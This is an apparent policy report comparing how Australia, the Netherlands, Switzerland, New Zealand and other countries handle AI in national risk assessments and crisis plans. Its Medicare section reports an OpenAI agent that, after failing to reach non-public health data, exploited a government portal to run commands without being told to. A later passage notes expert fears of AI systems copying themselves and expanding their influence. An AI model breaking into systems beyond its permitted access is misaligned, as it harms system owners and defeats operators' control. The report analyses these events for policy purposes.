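As with New Zealand's unpublished scores, outsiders cannot tell whether a government has kept its result on AI secret or never assessed AI at all. The difference affects what critics can reasonably ask for, because a government with a secret result could publish it, or at least a summary, while one that has never assessed AI would have to do that first.

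### A known secret: climate risk

The Australian government has withheld a report by the Office of National Intelligence on climate change as a threat to national security. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told a senator that the report's timing, content and judgements were all classified, according to The Canberra Times. Several members of parliament outside the main parties wanted a declassified version, and pointed out that the United States had published similar reports. The government refused to release even a redacted version, according to SBS's *Labor won't release climate report on national security threat*, though Foreign Minister Penny Wong said the report would inform its climate policy.

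The National Climate Risk Assessment, a separate study, was partly public from an early stage. Its first-stage report, *National climate risk assessment*, used a quick qualitative analysis to identify 56 nationally significant risks and choose 11 for closer study. From 2024 the government withheld the assessment from the public, which became one subject of an inquiry. The inquiry's report, *Climate risk assessment*, calls the assessment "sobering reading".

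Neither study is about AI, but the intelligence report shows that the public can know a secret assessment exists without seeing any of it. Ministers confirmed that the report existed and defended withholding it. A similar statement about AI would be good evidence that a secret result exists.

### AI in Australia's risk documents

The most explicit official judgement on AI comes from Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre, which publishes a yearly review of risks to essential services. Mills (2026) reports in *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* that the centre classifies AI as a "dominant threat multiplier" in its 2026 review, which covers energy, water, transport, banking, health and communications.

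A threat multiplier amplifies other threats, as AI does in the Dutch services' analysis. The word "dominant" suggests that officials consider AI more important than other amplifiers, but it doesn't show how AI ranks against a cyclone or a pandemic.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, recorded more than 1,500 cyber security incidents in 2025–26, up 20%, according to Mills. It also issued more than 4,400 warnings to organisations, up 80%. Neither figure counts AI-related cases separately, and the number of warnings depends partly on how readily the agency issues them. Australia joined the June 2026 international warning about AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026).

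The document closest to a national list of hazards is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024). It lists 13 hazards, including cyber incidents, energy shortages, terrorism and space weather but not AI, and has a further category for "novel or ambiguous" hazards.

The framework is a crisis plan, not a risk assessment. It sets out who coordinates the response to an emergency and explicitly excludes prevention and risk reduction. Its list of hazards gives no likelihoods or impacts, so the absence of AI shows only that officials had not given it a category of its own, not that they consider it a minor danger.

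As of April 2026, the latest version of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* (2025) was from September 2025. Its version history lists only "minor administrative updates" for that version. The department reviews the framework every year, so there may now be a newer one.

### Who would lead in an AI emergency

For each hazard, the framework names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a lead official. It has no category for AI, so responsibility for an AI emergency would depend mainly on what the AI had damaged. The table applies the 2024 list to four hypothetical emergencies.

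| Emergency | Closest category | Lead minister | Coordinating agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into government computers | Cyber incident | Cyber security | Department of Home Affairs |
| Faulty AI software cuts off power to several cities | Energy supply crisis | Energy | Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water |
| Terrorists use AI to plan an attack | Terrorist incident | Home affairs | Department of Home Affairs |
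| An AI system causes harm that no existing plan covers | Novel or ambiguous hazard | Emergency management, by default | National Emergency Management Agency, by default |

The cyber category is broad enough to include many AI accidents. It covers any "unwanted or unexpected" event that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a network or its data, even without a human attacker. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, a senior official in Home Affairs, would normally lead the response under the Australian Cyber Response Plan.

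The category for novel hazards is a fallback for dangers that nobody anticipated and no existing plan can handle. The emergency management agency takes charge only until the government agrees on a more suitable lead, and it has no national plan to follow. AI doesn't fit this category well, because officials have already warned about it in public.

Australia's AI Safety Institute opened within the industry department in early 2026, so it has no role in the 2024 framework. Its staff might understand why a model had behaved dangerously, but they would not automatically be included in a response under the framework.

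### The case for an AI category

The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that the government should add AI incidents to the framework as an explicit category and write a crisis plan for them. It says they do not fit neatly under any listed hazard, even cyber incidents. For example, a chatbot could coach many people through something dangerous while every network and database worked normally. It cites China as a model because Chinese guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

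The government has neither accepted nor rejected the idea. According to The Strategist, the government promises in its National AI Plan to prepare for "any potential AI-related incident", and officials are evaluating how AI harms fit within the framework. This suggests that the government had not yet decided AI's place in the crisis plan when the National AI Plan came out, rather than that it had decided in secret.

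There is a reasonable case for keeping the present list, because the prime minister's department works with other agencies to choose a coordinator for hazards that are not on it, according to where the main consequences fall. This would work well if an AI failure damaged only the electricity grid, but less well if it also disrupted hospitals and welfare payments, since several departments would have a similar claim to lead.

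Adding AI would have a precedent, since the government added an annex on cyber incidents in September 2023. The annual review is an obvious opportunity to make a similar change. The Australian National Audit Office found the framework largely appropriate but made five recommendations, including some to improve these annual updates. The prime minister's department agreed to the four that concerned it.

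The Strategist's proposal would give AI a lead minister and a plan, but it would not create a public risk register, because nobody would have to publish how likely an AI emergency was or how much harm it could do. The critics who argued for publishing the climate assessments wanted something closer to a register, because they wanted the public to see the government's judgement of the danger.

### The Medicare portal breach

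In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website without being told to. OpenAI had asked the agent, which used an unreleased model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

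The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or login details.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
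| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, uses for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
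| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach and a review |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which is consistent with the table because it was still 18 June in the United States.

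OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, taking almost two months to find the breach and another four weeks to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that it should have warned those affected much sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

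The government's own communication was also slow. The crisis framework makes the National Cyber Security Coordinator the usual lead official for cyber incidents, but she learned of this one nine days after OpenAI's email. Officials may not have broken the framework's rules, which apply only to events that need an immediate response outside normal business, and Services Australia had rated the impact as "low".

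That rating was still partly provisional on 18 September, because staff were searching the portal's logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI had reported. An early low rating is a weak reason to leave out the officials who would have to take over if it proved wrong.

The breach gives The Strategist's argument some support. On 19 September an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether Services Australia had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of cyber security replied that it had not, because staff had concentrated on the breach as a cyber incident. They had good reason to close the security hole first, but a cyber investigation might not establish why the AI agent had ignored the limits on its access or whether the same model might do so elsewhere. An AI category could have brought in the institute earlier, though it would not have shortened the delay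 in reading OpenAI's email.

Ministers described the harm as small but the behaviour as serious. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", while Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Marles also said the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared normal, with access only to public information. The later documents show that the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of those sites, which belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

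Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This is not very reassuring, because an unsophisticated method still worked against a government system. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Official counts of cyber incidents may therefore miss some that AI agents cause, which would make past frequency an even weaker guide to how likely such incidents are.

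### What the government changed

Services Australia closed the vulnerable old Medicare portal, and the data moved to a more secure site. Home Affairs then ordered all federal departments and agencies to look for weaknesses that AI and other new technologies could exploit, according to Playtech's *După incidentul OpenAI, sistemele informatice intră sub lupă*, a Romanian report that draws on Australia's ABC News. The deadline was the end of 2026 for the most important systems and the end of March 2027 for the rest. These checks also help against human attackers, so they are useful even if another AI breach is unlikely.

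The prime minister's department led the review of the incident, with help from cyber security officials, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*, it covered five subjects:

- when and how organisations must report AI-related incidents
- who in government is responsible, and when officials must alert others
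- what AI companies must tell the government
- whether laws and penalties deter such incidents
- how to strengthen government networks

The department also intended the review to inform separate work on crisis management arrangements. It did not ask the reviewers to estimate how likely a worse AI incident was or to compare AI with other national risks.

In November the government published the 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which relies partly on reporting by the Guardian and Reuters. One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. A third is to examine changes to criminal law, including a possible offence for developers that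 fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

Albanese's announcement was firmer than the recommendation on reporting. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government said AI companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue" and open them to evaluation. Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese also promised a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and that the government planned to introduce the legislation in 2027. These duties did not yet exist in November 2026.

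There is no clear sign that the breach changed a national risk document or the crisis framework. The critical infrastructure review's description of AI became public after the breach, but the timing alone does not show that the breach led to it. The review of the incident could still lead to changes in the crisis framework. So far, the breach's most visible effects are security checks and plans for new laws, which could reduce the risk or reveal it sooner without adding AI to any national list.

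Mandatory reporting could nevertheless help a future risk assessment. Officials would know about more incidents and near misses, and could see whether they were becoming more frequent or more harmful. How much it helped would depend on what had to be reported. If the rules covered only successful break-ins, for example, officials would not hear about the agent's failed attempt at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

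### Which explanation fits Australia

The available evidence suggests that Australia has no national ranking of AI because it has no assessment that compares different kinds of risk. Its published documents cover separate fields, such as climate and critical infrastructure, while its crisis framework covers many hazards without scoring them. A classified comparison could exist. The framework mentions the federal government's role in coordinating threat and security risk assessments but does not describe their contents.

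Australian officials have assessed some of the risks from AI. The infrastructure review considers AI as an amplifier, and the June warning covers its use in cyberattacks. But neither gives the public an estimate of the likelihood and impact of AI risks to compare with those of other dangers.

After the Medicare review, the government published what it would do but not what the reviewers had found. Some of this secrecy may be justified, because details of how the agent got in could help attackers find similar flaws, and companies might share less if they expected everything to become public. These reasons are weaker for findings about how officials communicated, especially since the government has already released many of their emails and messages. Even the full findings would not show how AI ranks among national risks, because they would cover only one incident and the arrangements for handling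 similar ones.

### Singapore's national risk analysis

Much less is publicly known about Singapore. According to a footnote in the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's risk report, Singapore has used an indicator-based method in its national risk analysis, so the absence of a known rank for AI is probably not due to the absence of a national assessment. But the footnote does not show whether the analysis included AI. Singapore may have assessed AI and kept the result secret, or it may have decided not to assess it.

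An indicator-based method generally relies more on measurable signs of danger than on one detailed scenario. For AI, analysts could measure how many hospitals and banks depend on the same supplier, or how long they could operate without it. The analysts would not need to agree on exactly how an AI system might fail, but the result would depend heavily on which signs they chose. For example, a count of shared suppliers would not measure the risk of disinformation or of an agent breaking into a government website.

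## Whether any country includes a catastrophic AI scenario

None of the countries covered here is known to score a catastrophic AI scenario, meaning one with harm far beyond what national emergency services prepare for, up to the collapse of states or human extinction. Several governments mention something that could be part of one. The Dutch intelligence services go furthest by raising the idea that AI could end humanity, though they reject it.

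### Three kinds of catastrophe

An AI catastrophe could take at least three forms:

- mass-casualty misuse, in which somebody uses AI to kill a very large number of people, for example by designing a contagious virus
- failure of vital systems, in which AI causes services such as electricity, water and payments to stop across a country for weeks
- loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop

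Emergency planners could partly cover AI misuse and system failure with existing scenarios. A hospital needs the same beds and protective clothing whether a virus came from an animal or from a laboratory that used AI. Loss of control over an AI has no close equivalent among floods, pandemics and power cuts, because the AI could keep causing damage while people attempted repairs.

For each country, the table gives the official position that comes closest to describing a catastrophic AI scenario. Exact words are in quotation marks, translated where necessary.

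| Country | Closest official position on AI | Kind of catastrophe | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons is "not ruled out" | Mass-casualty misuse | A scenario and a score |
| Netherlands | Careless use could lead to "the failure of vital processes" | Failure of vital systems | A scenario and a score |
| Netherlands | The chance that AI's control over people will affect national security is "very small" | Loss of control | A scenario and a score |
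| New Zealand | "Technological disruption due to adoption or misuse" of new technologies | Possibly failure of vital systems | Any example of mass harm from AI |
| Australia | AI is a "dominant threat multiplier" for essential services | Failure of vital systems | A scenario in which AI is the cause |
| Finland | AI is a tool for cyberattacks | Failure of vital systems | An entry for AI |
| Canada | "Artificial intelligence runs wild" | Loss of control, but only in the title | A definition in which people lose control |
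| Ireland | "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" | None in particular | A scenario and a score |
| Belgium | AI is one of eleven "emerging risks" | None in particular | A score |
| Spain | AI helps people carry out other threats | None in particular | A place among the 16 scored risks |

Only the Dutch services mention all three kinds, each in a paragraph or less. The table covers only published material, and some governments may have written catastrophic scenarios that they keep secret. Singapore is not in the table because it publishes too little.

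None of the 44 hazards in the Swiss analysis is AI, and the latest update shows no move towards including it. According to the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), officials wrote new files on rockfall, heavy rain and gas shortages. They also dropped data centre failure, which they said "no longer carries the critical relevance it had five years ago". This is surprising because most AI services run in data centres, and Finland's 2026 assessment includes a terrorist threat to data centres.

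### The Dutch rejection of extinction

The clearest official rejection is in the introduction to the December 2024 analysis by AIVD, MIVD and NCTV. They write that extreme views do not do justice to the facts, and that AI is not the solution to every problem but "will certainly not mean the end of humanity" (*zal ook zeker niet het einde van de mensheid betekenen*). "Certainly" is a strong word for a claim they support with no source, argument or estimate. The tone may be firm because the introduction is for a broad public and asks readers to take a nuanced view of AI.

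The services are more careful about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people in every field. They write that most experts agree it is "still an open question" whether such AI will ever exist. For this they cite a 2021 report by the Scientific Council for Government Policy and two press articles from April and September 2023. The report is older than ChatGPT, and none of the three sources is a survey of AI researchers, so they are poor evidence of what most experts thought at the end of 2024.

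The services also argue from the limits of existing models. AI could outperform people in a growing number of specific fields, but not across the full range of human intelligence. Everything that seemed new in a model's output still came from historical data, and the services doubted that a model could produce truly original ideas. These limits of 2024 models are weak evidence about whether general AI will ever exist, particularly since the services themselves expected AI to keep developing very quickly.

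Loss of control gets one paragraph near the end. The three bodies report that some experts fear it could happen in two ways: people might leave more and more important decisions to AI, or AI systems might try to expand their own influence. Such systems would be harder to control if they could survive on their own, copy themselves and modify themselves. No system could do this at the time, but the three bodies did not entirely rule it out and noted recent research in which advanced models had performed some of the relevant tasks. They concluded that the idea of loss of control was contested and that the chance of it ever affecting national security was very small for the time being.

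This paragraph is hard to reconcile with the introduction. If AI might one day escape human control, officials cannot rule out that it will end humanity unless they have a reason to think people would survive the loss of control, and the services give none. The Dutch national assessment also does not exclude dangers just because they are very unlikely. Its likelihood scale has a separate step for scenarios with a chance below 0.05% within five years.

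### Whether later Dutch documents revise it

Dutch officials have become much more worried about AI in cyberattacks since 2024, but they have not published a new assessment of loss of control or extinction. The government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) still relies on the 2022 risk assessment.

In 2024 the services could not clearly see AI's influence on actual cyberattacks, but the AIVD writes in its annual report for 2025 that people with limited technical knowledge can use generative AI to automate a growing part of an attack. The NCTV concludes in its 2026 cyber security assessment that attackers demonstrably use AI in every phase of an attack, according to Blik op Nieuws' *NCTV* (2026). The time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it has fallen from days to a few hours. Malware can query an AI model during an attack and have its own code rewritten,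 according to Nieuws.nl's *NCTV waarschuwt*.

The NCTV now considers a disruptive cyber incident in the Netherlands inevitable. This assessment comes closer to a scenario in which vital systems fail, but a disruptive incident could still fall far short of a catastrophe. The justice minister, David van Weel, thinks protection remains possible because defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses.

After this change, the three bodies still see AI as an amplifier of existing threats. In a joint statement with the police, the public prosecutor and others, they said that AI makes cyberattacks larger, more complex and more frequent, according to Blik op Nieuws' *AI versnelt en vergroot de dreiging*. They warn that poor defences lead to long failures of vital systems. They also say that attackers do not need the most advanced models, so their concern does not depend on any future breakthrough, and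 they still recommend better basic security.

Ministers have been more willing to discuss human control, though only when members of parliament asked. Answering questions in Zwinkels and Aerdts (2026), *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)*, the state secretary for the digital economy, Willemijn Aerdts, shared experts' concerns that increasingly autonomous AI assistants pose risks to safety, privacy, mental health and human control. Five weeks later, a parliamentary committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop or further regulate development. Aerdts (2026) began her reply, *Beantwoording vragen V-100 over AI en de impact op toekomstige generaties*, by observing that AI is gradually getting better at more and more tasks. These answers do not estimate a likelihood or describe a scenario.

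In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, Dassen, a member of parliament, complains of an "alarming lack of urgency" in parliament and says politicians discuss the risks almost entirely in the abstract. His criticism also applies to the risk assessment, since officials would have to be specific to score a scenario.

The closest thing to a revision came in October 2026, when the head of the AIVD, Simone Smit, said on a podcast that the service increasingly sees AI as "perhaps even" a threat in its own right, according to Metro's *AIVD-baas waarschuwt voor AI als eigenstandige dreiging* (2026). In 2024 her service had written that the technology itself was not a threat. But she had just described AI as a geopolitical instrument, so she may have meant the power that AI gives to some states rather than AI that escapes control. Her remark was also hedged and made on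 a podcast, so it does not replace a written analysis by three organisations.

Events have also weakened the 2024 position. In June 2026, an AI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal without instructions from OpenAI, which found out only weeks later. The breach shows that an AI system can ignore limits on its access in the real world, which is a reason for the Dutch services to look at loss of control again. It is not evidence that extinction is likely, because the agent caused little damage and did not copy itself or resist attempts to stop it.

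### How extreme scenarios drop out

A government can leave out catastrophic AI without deciding to, because risk assessment methods filter out many extreme scenarios, whatever their cause. The Swiss method is one example.

Swiss officials outline "significant", "major" and "extreme" versions of each hazard, but experts score only the major one. In the major version of a power shortage, for example, supply falls by 30% and no uncontrolled blackout occurs. In the extreme version, supply falls by 40%, the network shuts down for periods over four weeks, and officials cannot rule out uncontrolled blackouts. The Federal Office for Civil Protection reasonably uses the same intensity for every hazard so that the scores are comparable. But if AI were on the list, experts might score a faulty system that disrupted several cantons, while a national collapse would appear only in the outline of the extreme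 version. The office calls extreme events "barely conceivable in Switzerland". Estonia uses the most likely crisis, which excludes even more scenarios.

Officials also favor hazards that have precedents, though not always strictly. Swiss officials choose hazards that have caused a disaster in Switzerland, hazards that have done major damage abroad and could plausibly do so at home, and hazards that merely have the potential to cause a disaster. A radiological bomb attack is on the list for its potential alone, and an AI catastrophe could qualify in the same way. But it would be at a disadvantage, because officials base their scenarios on known events as far as possible, and no AI catastrophe has happened. Canadian officials first chose the costliest hazards, which ruled out any danger without past losses.

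The catalogue from which Swiss officials choose hazards includes only those that civil protection and its partner organisations are responsible for, and even an extreme event must be one they could manage together. This makes sense for a document that cantonal crisis teams use to plan exercises and buy equipment. But these criteria exclude any scenario in which the state itself stops functioning, however likely it is, and they do not assign responsibility for it to any other body.

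EU law leaves some room for such scenarios, since its reporting duty extends, where appropriate, to improbable key risks with a high impact.

### A capped scale: a worked example

Even when an assessment includes an extreme scenario, its impact scale may rate that scenario no higher than an ordinary disaster. Suppose Dutch experts scored two scenarios in which terrorists use AI to develop a disease. In the first, the disease kills 12,000 people. In the second, it kills 12 million, about two-thirds of the population. Both would get the top rating for deaths, which starts at 10,000 and has no upper limit.

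Likelihood then puts them in the wrong order. Suppose the smaller outbreak has a 1% chance of happening within five years and the larger one a 0.01% chance. On the Dutch scale the smaller outbreak is "somewhat likely" and the larger one "very unlikely". If they also have the same overall impact, the smaller outbreak looks like the greater risk. Multiplying deaths by probability gives the opposite result:

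- smaller outbreak: 12,000 × 1% = 120 expected deaths
- larger outbreak: 12,000,000 × 0.01% = 1,200 expected deaths

The Swiss method has a similar cap, but experts can avoid it by giving an exact number of deaths instead of choosing a class. If they choose the top class, which also starts at 10,000 deaths, the analysis counts 17,000. The analysis then values each death at 7.4 million francs, so any scenario in that class comes to about 126 billion francs. With an exact number, the method can distinguish a disaster from a catastrophe. A scenario with 12,000 deaths would come to about 89 billion francs, and one with 6 million deaths to about 44 trillion.

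Raising the Dutch cap would be easy, since three more tenfold steps would separate the two outbreaks. But assessors would still have to estimate likelihood, which is much harder. If the true chance of the larger outbreak were 0.001%, its expected deaths would equal those of the smaller one, while at 0.1% they would be a hundred times as high. Experts have no record of past AI catastrophes to help them choose between these two probabilities.

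### Boyd and Wilson's case for including catastrophes

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, the researchers who criticised New Zealand's register for its lack of detail, also want it to cover global catastrophes. Their 2023 NZCat report ranked the actions the country most needed to take against national risk. The first was a comprehensive national risk assessment that "explicitly includes global catastrophic risks", and the second was a new national fuel plan.

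They repeated the argument when officials consulted the public on the draft resilience briefing in 2025, asking the government to consider advanced AI, along with international conflict, engineered pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI is still not among the six risks that the final version examines in depth, although Boyd and Wilson point out that three of the six (pandemics, volcanic activity and space weather) could be global. Officials did add a passage on one kind of natural global catastrophe, a very large eruption like that of Mount Tambora in 1815, which could cause crop failures, famine and trade disruption around the world.

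New Zealand divides risks into hazards and threats, which makes AI harder to include. Boyd and Wilson observe that some global risks are neither natural hazards nor malicious threats to New Zealand. For example, if an American company lost control of an AI system, New Zealand could lose its imports or internet connections even though nobody intended to harm it.

Their most useful idea is to plan for the ways a catastrophe would affect the country. Many causes would have similar effects, which they group into three pathways: less sunlight for crops, the loss of infrastructure such as fuel and electricity supplies, and the spread of disease. AI could plausibly cause the last two. The government could work out how to feed people and run hospitals during a month without fuel imports, and the plan would be useful after a war, a solar storm or an AI-caused failure. The government would not need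 to know how likely each of these is.

Boyd and Wilson also propose an independent parliamentary commissioner for catastrophic risk, or a national chief risk officer, to check that every major risk has a department responsible for it. That official could ask why the register lists AI only as a security threat. The proposal is timely because the government has disbanded its National Hazards Board and is rearranging how it oversees national resilience.

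They make a stronger case for preparation than for ranking. The 2026 fuel crisis gave them a concrete example of how events abroad could cut off an island country. They have no comparable example for AI. They name it as a catastrophic risk but don't describe how the catastrophe would unfold, so officials who accepted their argument would still have to write the AI scenario themselves.

### Objections

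The difficulty of quantifying a catastrophic AI scenario is a good argument against giving it a precise score, but not against describing it. If experts can't tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.001%, the scenario's place on the matrix is close to a guess, which could make the assessment less useful and divert money from floods that happen every few years. Belgium already lists AI without a score. The Federal Office for Civil Protection says that detailed scenarios help to avoid surprises and guard against false precision, because they make planners think through a chain of events instead of relying on a single number.

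Another objection is that small states cannot prevent these events. New Zealand has no control over how American or Chinese companies train their models. But it has no control over solar storms either, and they are on its register because the country can prepare for the consequences. The objection is stronger for more severe harms. Stocks of fuel and food could save many lives if AI disrupted global trade for a month, but no civil defence plan would help if humanity died out. A small state could only help prevent extinction, through diplomacy and regulation, which are not the job of emergency planners.

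Catastrophic AI could be left to foresight bodies, which can look decades ahead and describe several futures without having to say which is likely. Policy Horizons Canada and Finland's Traficom have both published AI scenarios in this way. But no department has to act on these scenarios, so a warning can remain in a foresight report for years.

Some countries connect their work on long-term trends or emerging risks to their risk assessments. Researchers at ETH Zurich help the Swiss office study long-term trends, and the office uses the results when it revises its list of hazards. In the Netherlands, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024) builds on the 2022 risk assessment and helps the government update how it carries out its security strategy. Ireland goes further by letting departments recommend moving an emerging risk into the scored assessment.

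A similar rule would suit loss of control. Foresight staff could describe the scenario and its warning signs, such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and officials would have to explain at each update why they had or had not moved it into the assessment. Planners could add an AI-assisted pandemic and a weeks-long failure of AI-dependent services now by adapting their existing scenarios for diseases and blackouts.

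## Why countries treat AI differently

No single reason explains how governments treat AI in their national risk assessments. The table includes two documents each for Ireland and Canada because different bodies in those countries treat AI differently. Canada's foresight ranking and Australia's crisis framework are useful comparisons, though neither is a national risk assessment.

| Country | Document and date | Responsible body | Public scores | Treatment of AI |
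|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | National Risk Register, 2025–26 | Prime minister's department | No | Named part of a wider technology entry |
| Ireland | Overview of Strategic Risks, 2024 | Prime minister's department | None exist | Named part of a wider technology entry |
| Ireland | National Risk Assessment for Ireland, 2023 | Task force chaired by the defence minister | Yes, for key risks | No known entry |
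| Netherlands | National risk assessment, 2022 | Research bodies and intelligence services | Yes | Amplifier, and an unscored long-term threat |
| Switzerland | National risk analysis, 2025 (published 2026) | Civil protection office | Yes | Trend in the outlook chapter |
| Finland | National risk assessment, 2026 | Interior ministry | In words only | Amplifier and trend |
| Estonia | National Risk Assessment, undated | Government Office | Summaries only | Not named in the published method |
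| Belgium | National risk analysis, 2023–2026 | National Crisis Centre | Yes, for most risks | Own entry, unscored |
| Spain | National security report for 2025 | Prime minister's office | Yes | Amplifier |
| Canada | National Risk Profile, 2023 | Public safety department | None for AI | No known mention |
| Canada | Disruptions on the Horizon, 2024 | Foresight centre | Yes, as ranks | Own entry |
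| Australia | Crisis Management Framework, 2024 | Prime minister's department | None exist | Not on the list of hazards |
| Singapore | National risk analysis, date unknown | Not public | No | Not public |

Eight of the eleven countries name AI in these documents. Only Canada publishes a rank for it, and that rank comes from its foresight centre, not the department that plans for emergencies.

### Countries also disagree about familiar risks

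Some of the variation may come from how countries assess risks rather than from AI itself. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, compares how nine European countries and the reinsurer Swiss Re assessed five cross-border risks: electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. The estimates of likelihood and impact differed noticeably, even though the countries' risk profiles for these hazards are correlated. A severe solar storm, for example, would affect neighbouring countries in much the same way, so many of the differences probably come from the assessors and their methods.

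*National disaster risk assessments in Europe* (Pursiainen and Rød, 2021) examines eight assessments from 2015 to 2019, including those of Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. It rates each one against the EU's guidelines and the international standard for risk management, and draws on interviews with some of the officials involved. It concludes that the assessments were too uneven in quality and too diverse in method for a scientifically sound comparison. Italy gave purely quantitative results, Denmark, Finland and Sweden gave only verbal descriptions, and the other four used graded scales.

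The two researchers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. All eight assessments predate ChatGPT, so the study is no guide to how these countries treat AI now. But its findings mean that a difference between two rows of the table may reflect different methods rather than different views of AI.

### The responsible body

How a risk assessment treats AI seems to depend more on the document's purpose than on the type of body that writes it. The prime ministers' departments of New Zealand and Ireland both keep broad lists of national risks that include AI. Switzerland's civil protection office and Canada's public safety department, which plan for emergencies, have no entry for AI in their assessments.

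But Belgium's National Crisis Centre also plans for emergencies and lists AI as an emerging risk. Australia's crisis framework comes from the prime minister's department and does not list AI. Spain's National Security Department belongs to the prime minister's office, yet AI is not among the 16 risks its experts score.

Ireland offers the best comparison because it has one assessment for strategic discussion and another for emergency planning. Both use horizon scanning and public consultation to find new risks, according to the OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, but only the first is known to have an AI entry. Since their methods are similar, their different purposes are the most likely explanation.

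*Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025* (2026), from the Swiss civil protection office (BABS), leaves espionage, the spread of nuclear weapons and organised crime to the intelligence service, the federal police and the government, which cover them in their own reports. AI-assisted espionage would therefore be outside its scope.

BABS does score armed conflict, although Lidén describes military risks as still an exception in national assessments. The Swiss army's own attack scenarios do not focus on the consequences for the population, so BABS worked with the army and the intelligence service on one that does. BABS could justify scoring an AI failure in the same way.

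When a risk affects several departments, there may be no one responsible for it. Ireland assigns each risk to a lead department but has no standard procedure for new risks that cut across departments, according to the OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks*. An American official told the OECD that leaders may be reluctant to take on a risk without extra resources. Israel partly avoids this problem by requiring ministries to plan for risks outside their explicit responsibilities.

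New Zealand fits this explanation, since its AI entry has a coordinating department. But the causation could be reversed, because officials may have named a coordinator only after deciding to list the risk.

### Rules that favour past and sudden events

Recent disasters clearly influenced the latest Swiss list, and AI had caused none comparable to them. BABS says that the threat of an energy shortage in the winter of 2022, the heavy rain of summer 2024, and the recent rockfalls at Brienz and Blatten confirmed the importance of its three new files.

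However, a country can assess a risk without having experienced a related disaster. BABS acknowledges that it lacks experience and statistics for solar storms and radiological bomb attacks, but its experts score both. New Zealand listed AI without having had an AI crisis. Australia has apparently still not added AI to a national list after the Medicare breach, though it may be too early to expect a change.

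Pursiainen and Rød found that some countries concentrated on well-known natural hazards and paid little attention to new threats, while most covered a wide range. Italy scored worst on this measure. A preference for familiar hazards may explain why some governments leave AI out, but not all governments share it.

In several countries, the treatment of AI fits with whether the assessment focuses on sudden events. Finland's assessment covers only fairly sudden incidents and treats AI mainly as a driver of other risks. New Zealand's register and Ireland's overview each name AI in an entry. The register accepts risks with "serious immediate and/or long-term effects", according to DPMC, and the overview also covers gradual change.

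But this rule cannot explain why Finland has no entry for a sudden AI failure, which would qualify under it. The Swiss list also includes drought, which develops slowly, so a scored assessment can include more than sudden events.

### The date of the edition

Newer risk assessments tend to give AI more space. New Zealand, Ireland and Finland made AI more prominent in their latest editions. The Dutch scores and the list behind Spain's survey predate ChatGPT, which helps explain why neither includes AI as a separate risk.

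The age of a risk assessment does not fully explain why it lacks an AI hazard. Switzerland's BABS published its analysis in February 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, and added no AI hazard.

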